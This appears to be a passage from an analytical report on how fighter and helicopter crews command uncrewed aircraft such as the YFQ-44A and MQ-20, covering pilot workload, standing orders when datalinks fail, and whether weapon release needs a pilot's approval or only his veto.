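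The public evidence on fighters is thinner. In The Drive's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying*, Steve Fino of the defence company Raytheon says that one pilot had been "essentially controlling four UAVs in a combat-relevant mission". He gives no workload or performance figures, and Raytheon is developing the system. In a Navy demonstration described in ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy* (2026), two real target drones defended patrol positions against simulated enemies. The F/A-18 directing them was virtual, so its pilot, if it had one, was not also flying a real jet.

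### The Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. By December 2026 it had ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the jets should enter service around the end of the decade and that the Air Force should have at least 500 by 2032.

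F-22 pilots will be the first to command the U.S. Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft from the air, and pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 will follow. Because the F-22 and F-35 have one seat, a pilot who looks down at a drone's display can leave the flying only to an autopilot, whereas a helicopter commander can leave it to the other pilot.

The pilot gives orders mostly through a touchscreen tablet. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used one to direct an MQ-20 over Nevada in a flight that General Atomics funded, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. In a second test in February 2026, the pilot could move individual waypoints or order combat patrols and "threat engagement tasks", according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). If a task goes slightly wrong, the pilot can correct it by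 moving waypoints, but a pilot who keeps doing this loses most of the time that tasks were meant to save.

Fino conceded that a tablet is not ideal, because pilots don't want another thing to look at in the cockpit. His team used one because it was quicker than changing the software that runs a fighter's own displays. His colleague Jason Clark, a former weapon systems officer, wanted it to take no more effort to command a drone than to talk to a human wingman.

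An F-22 pilot first commanded one of the new aircraft, a prototype YFQ-44A, in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that he sent it broad instructions, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many orders he gave, how often he checked the aircraft, or what he had to do in his own jet meanwhile.

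In each of these flights, the pilot directed a single drone. Trevithick notes that earlier proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter and that the number the Air Force now expects is unclear. A successful flight with one drone is weak evidence that a pilot could direct three, because a pilot with one drone never has to switch between drones or deal with two that need attention at once.

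Senior officers do not claim to have solved the problem. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who helps run the Air Force's acquisition office, said at a conference on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators, and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. He wanted the choices facing a pilot in combat to be largely intuitive, like using a phone. The comparison is slightly awkward because a pilot, unlike most phone users, may have to judge whether a suggested target is lawful.

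Official testers have said more about the need to measure workload than about the results. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, calls it "more critical than ever" to assess operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes an exercise with the new aircraft at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which the Air Force's own operational testers observed, but it gives no workload findings. Trevithick's *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026) reports that a larger exercise, Emerald Flag, was to test the drones alongside crewed aircraft. That exercise would be a good opportunity to count orders and checks as well as sorties.

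### The Army's helicopters

Army crews have more practical experience with teaming. Crews of the AH-64E, the current Apache, can view video from some of the Army's drones and control the drones' sensors and flight path. The Army used RQ-7 Shadow drones as scouts for its Apaches after it retired the crewed OH-58D scout helicopter in 2017. Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army Aviation Center of Excellence, said the Shadow was a great platform but had not brought the integration the Army needed.

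Baker described pilots' workload in remarks reported in Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He said pilots now have several iPads, several data feeds and a growing number of radios, and that this is not where the Army needs them to be. He recalled that the old scout crews did not call him every two seconds, and he wants drones that share what their sensors find and avoid threats together "without having to go back to a cockpit on every single spot report".

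That was partly because he could rely on a scout crew to judge what was worth a call. A drone that reports less reduces the need for checks only if it leaves out the right things. Baker said the Army had experimented with and tested such behaviour, but he gave no results.

The Army is also trying new kinds of aircraft. In July 2026, a Black Hawk launched Altius-700 drones during an exercise in California, according to Portal Obronny's *Dron odpalony z Black Hawka uderzył w cel. USA pokazują nowe możliwości*. One version of this drone is a flying munition that can reportedly hit targets up to 160 kilometres away, though it is unclear whether the Black Hawk carried that version. At such distances, the crew would depend entirely on a data link to know what the drone was doing. Simkins (2026) reports in *Thunderstruck* that Anduril unveiled Thunder, an uncrewed attack rotorcraft designed to operate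 with crewed attack helicopters, in the same month.

### When the link fails

Terrain, jamming or a broken radio can cut that link. In a test described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, the pilot's orders reached an MQ-20 by satellite, and the drone sent back its position, height and speed. If such a link fails, the display can show only the drone's last reported position. After two minutes at 400 knots, the drone could be 25 kilometres from there.

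Since the pilot can no longer give orders, the uncrewed aircraft needs standing orders that he or his commanders set beforehand.

| Standing order | Where it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | Training, or when losing the aircraft would be costly | An enemy can send the drones home by jamming them |
| Hold position until the link returns | Short interruptions behind a hill | The drone burns fuel and is easy to find |
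| Continue the task | Reconnaissance along an agreed route | The order may be out of date |

The crew still has work to do under any of these options. If a scout returns early, somebody has to reassign its route. If it continues, the crew has to treat the ground ahead as unscouted until the report arrives. If three drones reconnect together, their reports may all arrive at once. A pilot also has to remember what each aircraft will do without him, so one standing order for the whole group would be easier to work with than the best order for each.

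The Air Force does not appear to have published the standing orders for its new aircraft. The Navy's method of loading a plan in advance would give a drone a plan to continue following, but it does not specify whether the drone should continue.

Permission to use weapons needs a separate rule. If the aircraft needs the pilot's consent to attack, a lost link stops the attack because his approval cannot arrive. But if it can attack unless he vetoes, losing the link lets the attack go ahead, since the software receives no objection whether he agrees or is being jammed. A veto over weapons is therefore only safe if the aircraft treats a lost link as a refusal.

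Under the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen if communications failed. The update that the White House ordered for September 2026 could change such requirements.

A target can also stop being lawful after the pilot approves it. Suppose a pilot approves an attack on a missile launcher, the link fails a minute later, and an ambulance then stops beside the launcher. The pilot might see the ambulance from his own aircraft and have a duty to call off the attack, but be unable to do so. A time limit would help, for instance by cancelling his approval two minutes after the last contact. But an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link for two minutes.

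In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. Air Force Materiel Command said the test emphasised "the retention of human oversight for weapon release". Oversight could mean that a person must approve each shot or only that a person can stop it. If the link is down, an aircraft that needs approval holds fire, but one that can fire unless stopped may still shoot.
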